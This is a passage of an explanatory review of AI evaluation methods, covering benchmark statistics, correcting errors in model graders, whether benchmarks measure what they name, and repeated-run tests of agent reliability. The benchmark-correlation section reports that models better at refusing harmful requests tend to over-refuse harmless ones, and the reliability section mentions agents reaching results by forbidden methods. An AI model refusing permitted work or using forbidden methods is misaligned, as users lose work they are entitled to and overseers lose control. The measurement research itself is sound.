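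Keller and colleagues ran 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave the widest intervals, averaging several runs per item gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The estimated accuracies hardly differed. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals much wider than necessary, because its standard error includes uncertainty from sampling items even though the benchmark's items are fixed. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so anyone claiming that one beats the other should specify which accuracy they mean.

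Mixed models also show where the variation comes from. A set of the language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables of data, their results on any one question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid, the questions varied less in difficulty, but the answers to each one were less consistent. An evaluator who wants a more certain score should therefore lean towards writing more questions for "Penguins in a Table" and towards repeating the existing questions in "Formal Fallacies". System reliability is also lower on "Formal Fallacies", since someone who asks the same question twice is more likely to get different answers.

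GPQA-Diamond labels its questions as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students or expert-level, but the typical estimated difficulty for the models was nearly the same in all three groups. Chemistry questions were harder for them than physics or biology. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for models than for people, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a model's success on the "expert" questions is weak evidence that it has advanced beyond the easier levels.

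Generalized accuracy means little unless the items resemble a random sample from some population, but benchmark writers usually pick and filter items by hand. The simple logistic model also assumes that one number captures an AI system's ability, which is wrong if the system is strong in physics and weak in chemistry. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than averages do, though analysts can check some of them against the data. Wang is more doubtful about item response theory for language models, because answers can vary so much from run to run that a few attempts reveal little about any single item. Testing many models repeatedly reduces that problem, but a company with 30 items and one run would do better with the paired comparison.

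### Checking the grader

Every calculation so far assumes the marks are correct. Model graders often score essays, conversations and other open-ended answers, and they make mistakes. To estimate how many, people mark a sample of the same answers, preferably chosen at random, without knowing which system wrote them.

For marks of right or wrong, the comparison gives two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. Researchers often report a single figure for agreement instead, which can mislead. If people pass 90 answers out of 100, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

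*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*,

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. For the grader that passes everything, both are 0.9 and kappa is zero.

Kappa in this form suits two fixed graders who sort answers into unordered categories. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends Fleiss' kappa for panels of three or more graders, Krippendorff's alpha for panels that use a rating scale or have missing marks, and the intraclass correlation for continuous scores from two graders. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share may differ across the field.

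Even when kappa is above 0.61, it is unsafe to analyse the grader's marks as if people had given them, for reasons shown in the next step. Many researchers do this after calling such a kappa "substantial", a label from an old scale for human raters.

### How grading errors reach the score

If a system's true accuracy is *θ*, and the grader has sensitivity *q₁* and specificity *q₀*, the share of answers the grader passes will on average be

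*p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)*.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). This grader would overstate a true accuracy of 40% as 54% and understate one of 90% as 84%, shrinking the gap between the two systems from 50 points to 30. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers, ordinary confidence intervals around such scores almost never contained the true accuracy. Grading more answers doesn't remove this error, because it is a statistical bias.

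Rogan and Gladen worked out a remedy in 1978 for medical screening tests, which is to solve the equation for the true rate:

*θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)*.

Correcting a raw score of 54% gives 40%. In practice, people have to estimate *q₀* and *q₁* from answers they have marked themselves, and the confidence interval has to account for the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues found that, with this grader and a raw score of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-marked answers.

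It may then be better to use the human marks alone. If a grader is equally good at spotting right and wrong answers, their mathematics implies that this correction beats averaging the same number of human marks only if the grader is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses, was good enough. One was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison.

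The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate with every system it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where that assumption reverses the result. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, a small Gemma model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than a small Qwen model. When a larger model, Mistral Large, graded their answers, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better with Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Averaging over two systems caused the same problem in Reynolds's example of the legal memos.

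### What prediction-powered inference corrects

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how far the grader's average is off and subtracts it. The estimate, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) write it in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, is

*θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)*,

where *p̂* is the share of answers the grader passes, and *Ŷⱼ* and *Yⱼ* are the grader's mark and the human mark on each of *m* other answers.

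Suppose an automated grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers. On a further 100, chosen at random, it passes 72 and people pass 60. The grader's pass rate is 12 points too high, so the corrected score is 58%. If it wrongly passed 15 of the 100 and wrongly failed 3, the standard error of the corrected score is 4.3 points. The 100 human marks alone would have given a standard error of 4.9 points, so adding the machine marks improves precision only modestly. A refinement called PPI++ relies more on the human marks when the grader is poor.

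Arawjo shows what can happen without such a correction. Six language models graded 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and their average marks agreed with those of trained human raters at a kappa of about 0.66. A standard test on the machine marks found a highly significant difference in quality between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human marks for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The models had marked essays on one topic slightly too high and essays on another slightly too low. When prediction-powered inference was used with human marks for 30 essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). If the essays had differed by the writers' dialect instead of by topic, the same error could have been mistaken for social bias in whatever wrote them.

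Better agreement does not prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, they were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures. A likely reason is that when a grader has little random error, even a small systematic error can be statistically significant and be mistaken for a real difference. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores however high the agreement is, using at least 30 human marks for each system or condition. Evaluators should also adjust the grader's instructions using answers outside the checking sample, because a grader tuned on that sample will look more accurate than it is.

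No correction can make up for a very poor grader. In the biology comparison, PPI++ with separate human marks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, and the interval did not include the true value. Lee and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference also gives wrong results if the share of correct answers differs between the human-marked answers and the answers under test, even when the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Rogan and Gladen's formula can handle that difference, but not a change in the grader's accuracy between systems. Drawing the human-marked answers at random from each system's own output guards against both problems.

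Even after correction, changing a few marks can erase a small gap between scores. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares conditions with 300 graded answers each. The smallest of its three differences would disappear if seven of the 600 marks behind it changed. If grading errors could move each condition's score by five points, only the largest difference would be sure to keep its direction.

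These methods also treat the human marks as correct. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where careful people will agree. But when people disagree, for example about whether a sentence stereotypes older workers, the correction only brings the score into line with the judgments of the people the evaluator asked.

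## Reviews and correlation studies: whether benchmarks measure what they name

A benchmark can give precise scores and still measure the wrong thing. One described as a reasoning test might mostly reward knowledge or skill at following formatting instructions. To look for this problem, some researchers read the papers that introduce benchmarks and note whether the makers defined what they meant to measure and gave evidence that they had measured it. Others run many models on many benchmarks and see which scores rise and fall together.

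### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues studied benchmarks by reading the papers that describe them. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then discarded the articles that looked irrelevant from their titles and abstracts, leaving 522. In a check on 50 articles, it kept eight of the nine relevant ones. Twenty-nine experts went through the 522 by hand, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered the same list of questions about each.

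| What the makers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

A definition often didn't settle what the phenomenon was. Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Their appendix lists 225 contested and 203 widely agreed definitions, which would put the share slightly above half, so "about half" is the safest reading.

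Makers also tended to choose items for convenience. They used only readily available data for 12.3% of the benchmarks and relied on it in part for another 27.0%. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks involved any random sampling. Convenient items can be unrepresentative. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers.

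The evidence of validity was sometimes weak. The 53.4% includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better than others did. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but their counts show that most of these were benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 papers actually made a comparison, for example between a model's marks on medical exam questions and how well it supports doctors.

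The reviewers judged that benchmark makers' claims fitted their own definitions in 435 cases and didn't in 18. Much of the overreach may therefore happen later, when other people quote a score without the definition, although claims also fit a definition more easily when it is loose.

Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers to test how far these answers depended on the reader. They gave the same answer 68.1% of the time. Bean and colleagues correct this for chance with a variant of Cohen's kappa that treats all possible answers as equally likely. It averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, which is moderate. Reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a benchmark was publicly available (kappa 0.939), but they agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon. With two possible answers, that gives a kappa of 0.073, hardly better than chance. For whether a paper gave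 evidence of validity, kappa was 0.305. The figures of 78.2% and 53.4% are therefore much less certain than they look. The disagreement may also reflect a problem with the papers, because if two experts can't tell whether a paper contains a definition, its readers will probably struggle too.

The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't describe the newest tests. Like any review of documents, it is also limited because how carefully a paper defines its terms and discusses validity may not reflect how sound its benchmark is. GSM8K, for example, came without an error analysis, but Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid.

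### What critics of benchmarks report

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about problems with benchmarks. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, but don't write on the Commission's behalf. They started from well-cited critical papers, then followed the references in those papers and the later work that cited them. Papers that proposed a new benchmark did not automatically qualify, whereas Bean and colleagues had read only papers that proposed one.

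Both reviews found, drawing on largely different material, that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. A collection of criticism can show how varied the faults are but not how common they are, because people rarely write critical papers about benchmarks that work. Eriksson and colleagues sort the faults into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial incentives and a narrow focus on English text.

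One of their examples shows why a good score needs explaining. A model appeared to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays very accurately, but it had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs had already been treated, so their X-rays showed a drain. Even a very careful definition of "collapsed lung" would not have revealed this problem, but the model's performance fell by over 20% when the researchers removed the images with drains.

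Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks aren't ready to be the main source of the assurances that policymakers want. They advise regulators not to treat a benchmark's citation count as a sign of quality, because researchers often cite benchmarks for reasons unrelated to their practical use. They also doubt that everyone needs to use the same benchmarks. They think regulators need a standard way to judge whether a particular benchmark deserves trust.

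*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a newer and larger review that draws on 373 studies, raises the same concern about construct validity. It cites both of the earlier reviews on this point, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also reports a study that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, so the ranking of the best models on those 29 may be mostly luck.

### How scores can test a label

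Two reasoning benchmarks may agree only because both are multiple choice and some models are better at multiple-choice questions. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod approach guards against this by measuring every trait by every method. An evaluator might test both reasoning and social bias, each with multiple-choice questions and with free-response questions, which makes four tests. The correlations between them could follow either of these invented patterns:

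| What two tests have in common | If scores reflect the concept | If scores reflect the format |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different format | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Different concept, same format | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Different concept, different format | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, a model's reasoning score hardly depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. In the right-hand column, the label "reasoning" on a multiple-choice test is misleading, because the model's score has more in common with its score on a multiple-choice test of bias than with its score on another reasoning test.

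AI benchmarks don't fit this design neatly. Their makers didn't coordinate, so many combinations of concept and format have no benchmark. Psychologists also normally compare a new test with one they already trust, but hardly any AI benchmark is trusted in that way. If two reasoning benchmarks give conflicting results, either could be flawed, or their makers may have meant different things by "reasoning".

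### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with a concept, based mainly on how its makers described it. Seventeen covered four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

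They then discarded eight benchmarks whose rankings of models they couldn't trust. Four were saturated, and the other four ranked models in a different order from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, apparently because the scores depended on answer format. One of these four was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. Its instructions told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items asked for a two-step route, with answers such as "west north". A model that obeyed the instructions would be marked wrong on these items, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52. The comparison with *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* could only catch large problems, because only three models appeared in both studies.

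Desai and colleagues took each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated the Spearman correlation between their rankings of models. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often didn't. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe text, many correlations were close to zero or negative. On average, the correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety concepts. Someone who chooses a model for its high score on one bias benchmark therefore can't assume that it would do well on another.

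Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Apart from summarisation, benchmarks of different capabilities correlated on average as strongly as benchmarks of the same one, and the difference between the two averages rounded to 0.00. Knowing that a benchmark is labelled "reasoning" rather than "knowledge" therefore does not help predict which other capability benchmarks it will correlate with.

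Rankings discard a lot of information, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They took two benchmarks at a time, hid 20% of the answers and predicted them with the logistic item model. One version of the item model gave each AI system a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict the hidden answers better. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one.

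Using separate abilities raised that chance by 0.011 when one benchmark was about reasoning and the other about knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were about reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another.

The method can detect a real distinction, such as the one between refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks measure whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks measure whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. With both scored so that higher is better, the average correlation between them was −0.42, so models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse too many harmless ones. Treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. Over-refusal benchmarks therefore appear to measure something that refusal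 benchmarks miss, as their makers intended.

### When format matters more than the concept

Benchmarks of social bias gave the clearest evidence that design affects scores. Desai and colleagues looked at BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, and at others that report separate results for gender and race. If gender bias and racial bias are distinct, a model's gender score on BBQ should agree more with its gender score on other benchmarks than with its race score on BBQ. Instead, correlations were on average 0.72 higher between scores for different groups on the same benchmark than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

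They also compared how concept and format affect the correlations between the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They sorted the benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free response marked by exact match, and free response marked by a model. In a regression, sharing a format raised the correlation between two benchmarks by 0.275, and sharing a concept raised it by 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks marked by a model and all others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

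These figures probably overstate the effect of format. In this comparison, every benchmark with a model grader is a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, is marked another way, so concept and format are hard to separate. The simpler analysis also counts any reasoning benchmark and any comprehension benchmark as having the same format, and capability benchmarks correlate strongly anyway. The multiple-choice part of SG-Bench is more direct evidence, because its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal tests, but it is a single case. A full version of Campbell and Fiske's design, with several reasoning tests marked by model graders and several multiple-choice refusal tests, would give a much firmer answer.

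Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, such as JSON. They recommend testing separately whether a model can produce the format, and letting it try again if it gets the format wrong, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

### A bias score that behaves like a reasoning score

An earlier study had suggested that accuracy on BBQ reflects reasoning. Desai and colleagues tested this with what they call a relabelling statistic, which is

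*(average correlation with benchmarks of the suspected concept) − (average correlation with benchmarks of the stated concept)*,

ignoring whether each correlation is positive or negative. A result above zero means that the benchmark sits closer to the suspected concept. For BBQ accuracy, with reasoning as the suspected concept and bias as the stated one, it was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

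One of the items suggests why. Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype about men, or because it fails to recognize that the information is missing. As models get better at recognizing this, their accuracy on such items will rise whether or not they have become less biased. This result doesn't apply to BBQ's separate bias score.

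The finding matters because developers rely on the accuracy figure. Desai and colleagues looked at 11 major model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result the developers reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A high figure may mostly reflect comprehension and logic, even if a buyer reads it as evidence of fairness.

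DecodingTrust's fairness test had a similar problem. Models have to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, sex, race and education, and they score worse if they predict high incomes more often for one group than for another. Scores on this test were more closely related to scores on knowledge benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks, with a relabelling statistic of 0.14. Models that did better on knowledge benchmarks tended to score as less fair, probably because they have learned that incomes in the United States differ by race and sex, and their predictions reflect that. The score alone can't show whether this is bias, because that depends on what the predictions are for.

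As a check, the researchers applied the statistic to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, with each of three capabilities as the suspected concept. The results ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so the statistic doesn't classify every benchmark as a measure of capability.

### What a weak or strong correlation can mean

A safety concept may have several parts that needn't go together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that weakly correlated safety benchmarks are badly made. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up marks for five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Similarly, a model might avoid stereotypes in stories but discriminate when it ranks job applicants. Two benchmarks could each measure one of these well and still disagree, so it would be wrong to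 call either result "the model's bias".

Random error also weakens correlations. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)*.

If two tests measure the same thing but each has a reliability of 0.6, their scores will correlate at only 0.6. Many of the benchmarks had hundreds of items, so low reliability probably doesn't explain the correlations near or below zero, but it could explain some of the moderate ones.

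Strong correlations can also mislead, because two measures can rise together without measuring the same thing. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Language models may likewise differ in some general ability that raises nearly all their capability scores at once. Desai and colleagues didn't remove such a general factor before comparing concepts, which they name as a limitation. Reasoning and knowledge could therefore be different abilities that improve together as developers build better models.

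Their results hold for newer systems. The researchers repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and those released later. Eight of the nine main results held in both groups. The ninth, the check on OR-Bench, pointed the same way but was less certain with fewer models. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21 among the older ones.

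### Separating size from ability

One candidate for the general factor is model size, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model. Larger models usually do better at almost everything. Kearns (2026) tried to separate size from ability in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford. He used a public leaderboard's results for 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

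Kearns first correlated the tasks directly and found an average correlation of 0.64. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.93, was "Penguins in a Table" and a task about the colours of objects, both of which involve looking up details in a list. He then fitted a curve for each task to predict a model's score from its size, and recorded how far each model's score was above or below the prediction. These differences still had an average correlation of 0.48 between tasks. Size thus accounts for part of the general factor, but a model that does better than its size predicts on one task still tends to do so on others. Good training data or methods could explain this.

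Next, Kearns used factor analysis, which explains many scores by a few hidden abilities. Its basic equation is

*x = Lf + e*,

where *x* is the list of a model's scores, *f* its hidden abilities (the factors), *L* a table of how strongly each score depends on each ability, and *e* the error that is specific to each task. Applied to the raw scores, this gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Earlier researchers had found something similar and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for size. His own model makes each ability depend on size, and it also puts the scores on a logistic scale, which allows for guessing and for the fact that scores level off near 100%. The dominant factor then split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation.

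The thesis presents this as a benefit of combining the two changes, but its comparisons suggest that adding information about size contributed little. With the logistic scale alone, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The three factors also still rose with size. The dominant factor seems to have come partly from treating percentages as a linear scale, on which a gain from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 89% to 99%.

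Kearns also checked whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a new task. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, fitted the relationship on the 80% of models that scored lowest on that task, and predicted the scores of the rest. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for model size alone. The advantage over the existing method wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The advantage over model size alone was much larger, so scores on other tasks contain useful information that size doesn't.

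Many entries on the leaderboard are slight variations on the same few models, so Kearns's sample of 4,395 models is equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Ilić and Gignac, who had studied an earlier version of the leaderboard, cut 3,862 models to 591 for this reason, while Kearns dropped only those with missing results. Kearns's approach also can't be applied directly to most leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish the number of parameters.

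### Releasing the answers item by item

These analyses require more than the average scores that developers usually publish. Desai and colleagues had to generate the answers themselves, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish every item, the exact test conditions, and each model's responses and marks. Its authors have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

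They illustrate the use of such data with another part of bAbI, which has puzzles about animals. In one puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the model has to work out what Emily fears. If these items measure deduction, a model's accuracy shouldn't depend on which animal is the answer. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" into another. Some models apparently tended to choose particular animals, perhaps because wolves seem frightening, and so did well whenever that animal was correct. An average score over all the items doesn't show this pattern.

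A simpler check is to correlate models' scores on one item with their totals on all the others. On a good item, models with high totals succeed more often. One item in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, had a correlation of 0.84. Others had correlations that were near zero or negative, which means that strong models did no better than weak ones, or did worse. Such an item may have a wrong answer in the key or an ambiguous question, but it may also be sound and measure something different from the rest, so someone still has to read it.

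Item-level data can support a benchmark as well as discredit it. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU whose makers wanted it to test more reasoning. The researchers found four main factors in its results. These seemed to follow the kind of thinking an item requires, such as multi-step calculation, more than its subject, which fits the makers' aim. The factor labels are tentative because GPT-5 proposed them after reading the items and the researchers then revised them.

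The main objection to publishing all this is that it makes contamination more likely. The paper replies that a standard list makes it easier for developers to filter out known items, and that outsiders can use published responses to investigate suspected cheating. But filtering works only if developers are willing to do it, and confirming cheating later doesn't restore the benchmark. The paper accepts that some data should be released only after a delay or only to approved researchers, and that some items should stay private.

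Releasing marks and item numbers without the text would avoid much of the risk. Researchers could still find the items on which strong models do worse than weak ones, and test whether two benchmarks measure separate abilities. But nobody could have discovered the pattern of sheep and wolves without seeing the answers.

Publishing the models' responses doesn't require running the test again, but someone has to convert the files to a common format, check them and upload them. A shared archive also needs maintenance and paid storage for years. Each evaluator has to prepare the data, mostly for the benefit of other researchers. A company whose model did well on average has another reason not to publish, since the item-level results might show that the average was misleading.

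## Repeated-run experiments: how reliably AI systems perform

An average score also does not show whether a system would succeed at the same task again. Most agent benchmarks run each task once, in a fixed environment, and report the share of tasks the agent completed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks repeatedly to see how much the results varied, how well agents handled small changes, and whether agents could detect their own failures. They found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy over two years of new models.

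### What engineers mean by reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This requires an agreed definition of failure and a known range of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents do not yet have either. An agent may reach the right result by a forbidden method, and it may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not specify. The researchers therefore looked at how older industries test equipment and found four recurring concerns.

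| Dimension | Question | Engineering practice |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system behave the same way when nothing has changed? | US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically. |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions get worse? | Carmakers test how vehicles respond to bad weather and failed sensors. |
| Predictability | Can people foresee its failures? | Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. |
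| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. |

"Safety" here covers only the harm an agent does while carrying out ordinary tasks. It excludes deliberate attacks and whether the agent has good goals.

The researchers split the four dimensions into 12 measures. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a post about the study, that they finalized the list before running any experiments so that their suspicion of slow progress couldn't influence the choice.

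### The experiment

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, and people typically answer over 90% of such questions correctly. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer, and changes bookings or issues refunds. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

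Agents attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, check the transcripts for broken rules. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so most of the variation in those models came from other sources, such as how busy the provider's servers were.

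### Same task, different result

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and both succeed 60% of the time. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four. Agent B solves every task in exactly three runs out of five. A user can learn which tasks to give agent A, but can't predict whether agent B will succeed on a given run.

Outcome consistency separates the two. If *p̂ₜ* is the share of runs in which the agent solves task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, then

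*C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²*.

For agent A, *p̂ₜ* is always 1 or 0, and both values give a consistency of 1. Agent B's consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that failed every time would also score 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, lists an agent with 17% accuracy whose outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15.

Two other measures show the same contrast in terms of tasks solved. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the share that it solves every time. If an agent has a 60% chance on each independent run, then over five runs

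*pass@5 = 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%* and *pass^5 = 0.6⁵ = 8%*.

Agent A scores 60% whether the measure is at least one success in five runs or success in all five. The first measure is enough for a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep one that works. An airline whose agent issues refunds unattended needs the second. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting how often all repeated trials succeed.

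The study's preprint calculated consistency incorrectly. Its formula used a variance estimate meant for samples from a larger population. With five runs, this made the variance 1.25 times the supposed maximum for every task with mixed results, and the formula gave all of these tasks a consistency score of zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Four readers noticed the error, and the corrected formula gives scores of 0.36 and 0.04, respectively. The range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper* predates the correction.

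Even the corrected formula overstates an inconsistent agent's reliability when there are few runs. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every run will average three successes per task over five runs, but by luck it will solve some tasks five times and others once. Its average score after five runs will be about 0.23, but with unlimited runs it would fall to 0.04. Scores from different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable.

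Across the 15 agents, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways of attempting a task. Costs also varied from run to run, especially on GAIA, and usually became less predictable as tasks got harder.

Rabanser and colleagues also report that agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Scores for the mix of actions ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for their order from 0.58 to 0.78. Part of that gap is built into the measures, because two runs with different mixes of actions can't have the same sequence. The order score can therefore never be higher than the mix score.

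### When conditions change

For robustness, the researchers compared accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

*R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_normal, 1)*.

An agent that drops from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. Because the ratio uses averages, an agent that newly failed ten tasks and newly passed ten others would score a perfect 1.

Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 when tools failed, but only two did when the wording of the task changed. The reworded tasks contained typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences to imitate hurried users. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that this is because the airline systems in τ-bench allow only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may search for the wrong thing.

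The wording test probably makes agents look more robust than they are, because GPT-4o's rewordings don't always require the same work as the original tasks. In one GAIA-style example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording names Paris, which saves the agent a step.

The high scores for tool failures also need some caution. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In their published pseudocode, however, the test software then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If the real code works the same way, the agent sees a failure in only

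*0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%*

of calls. Much of the credit for recovering would then belong to the test software.

The remaining test changed the format of data but kept its meaning, for example by changing a flight time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. Most agents handled this well, but the researchers point out that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in use, where a company may replace a whole database or a tool's interface.

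### Whether an agent can tell when it has failed

An agent that makes mistakes can still be useful if it knows which of its answers to doubt. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success, so an agent that says it is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. To measure it, the researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

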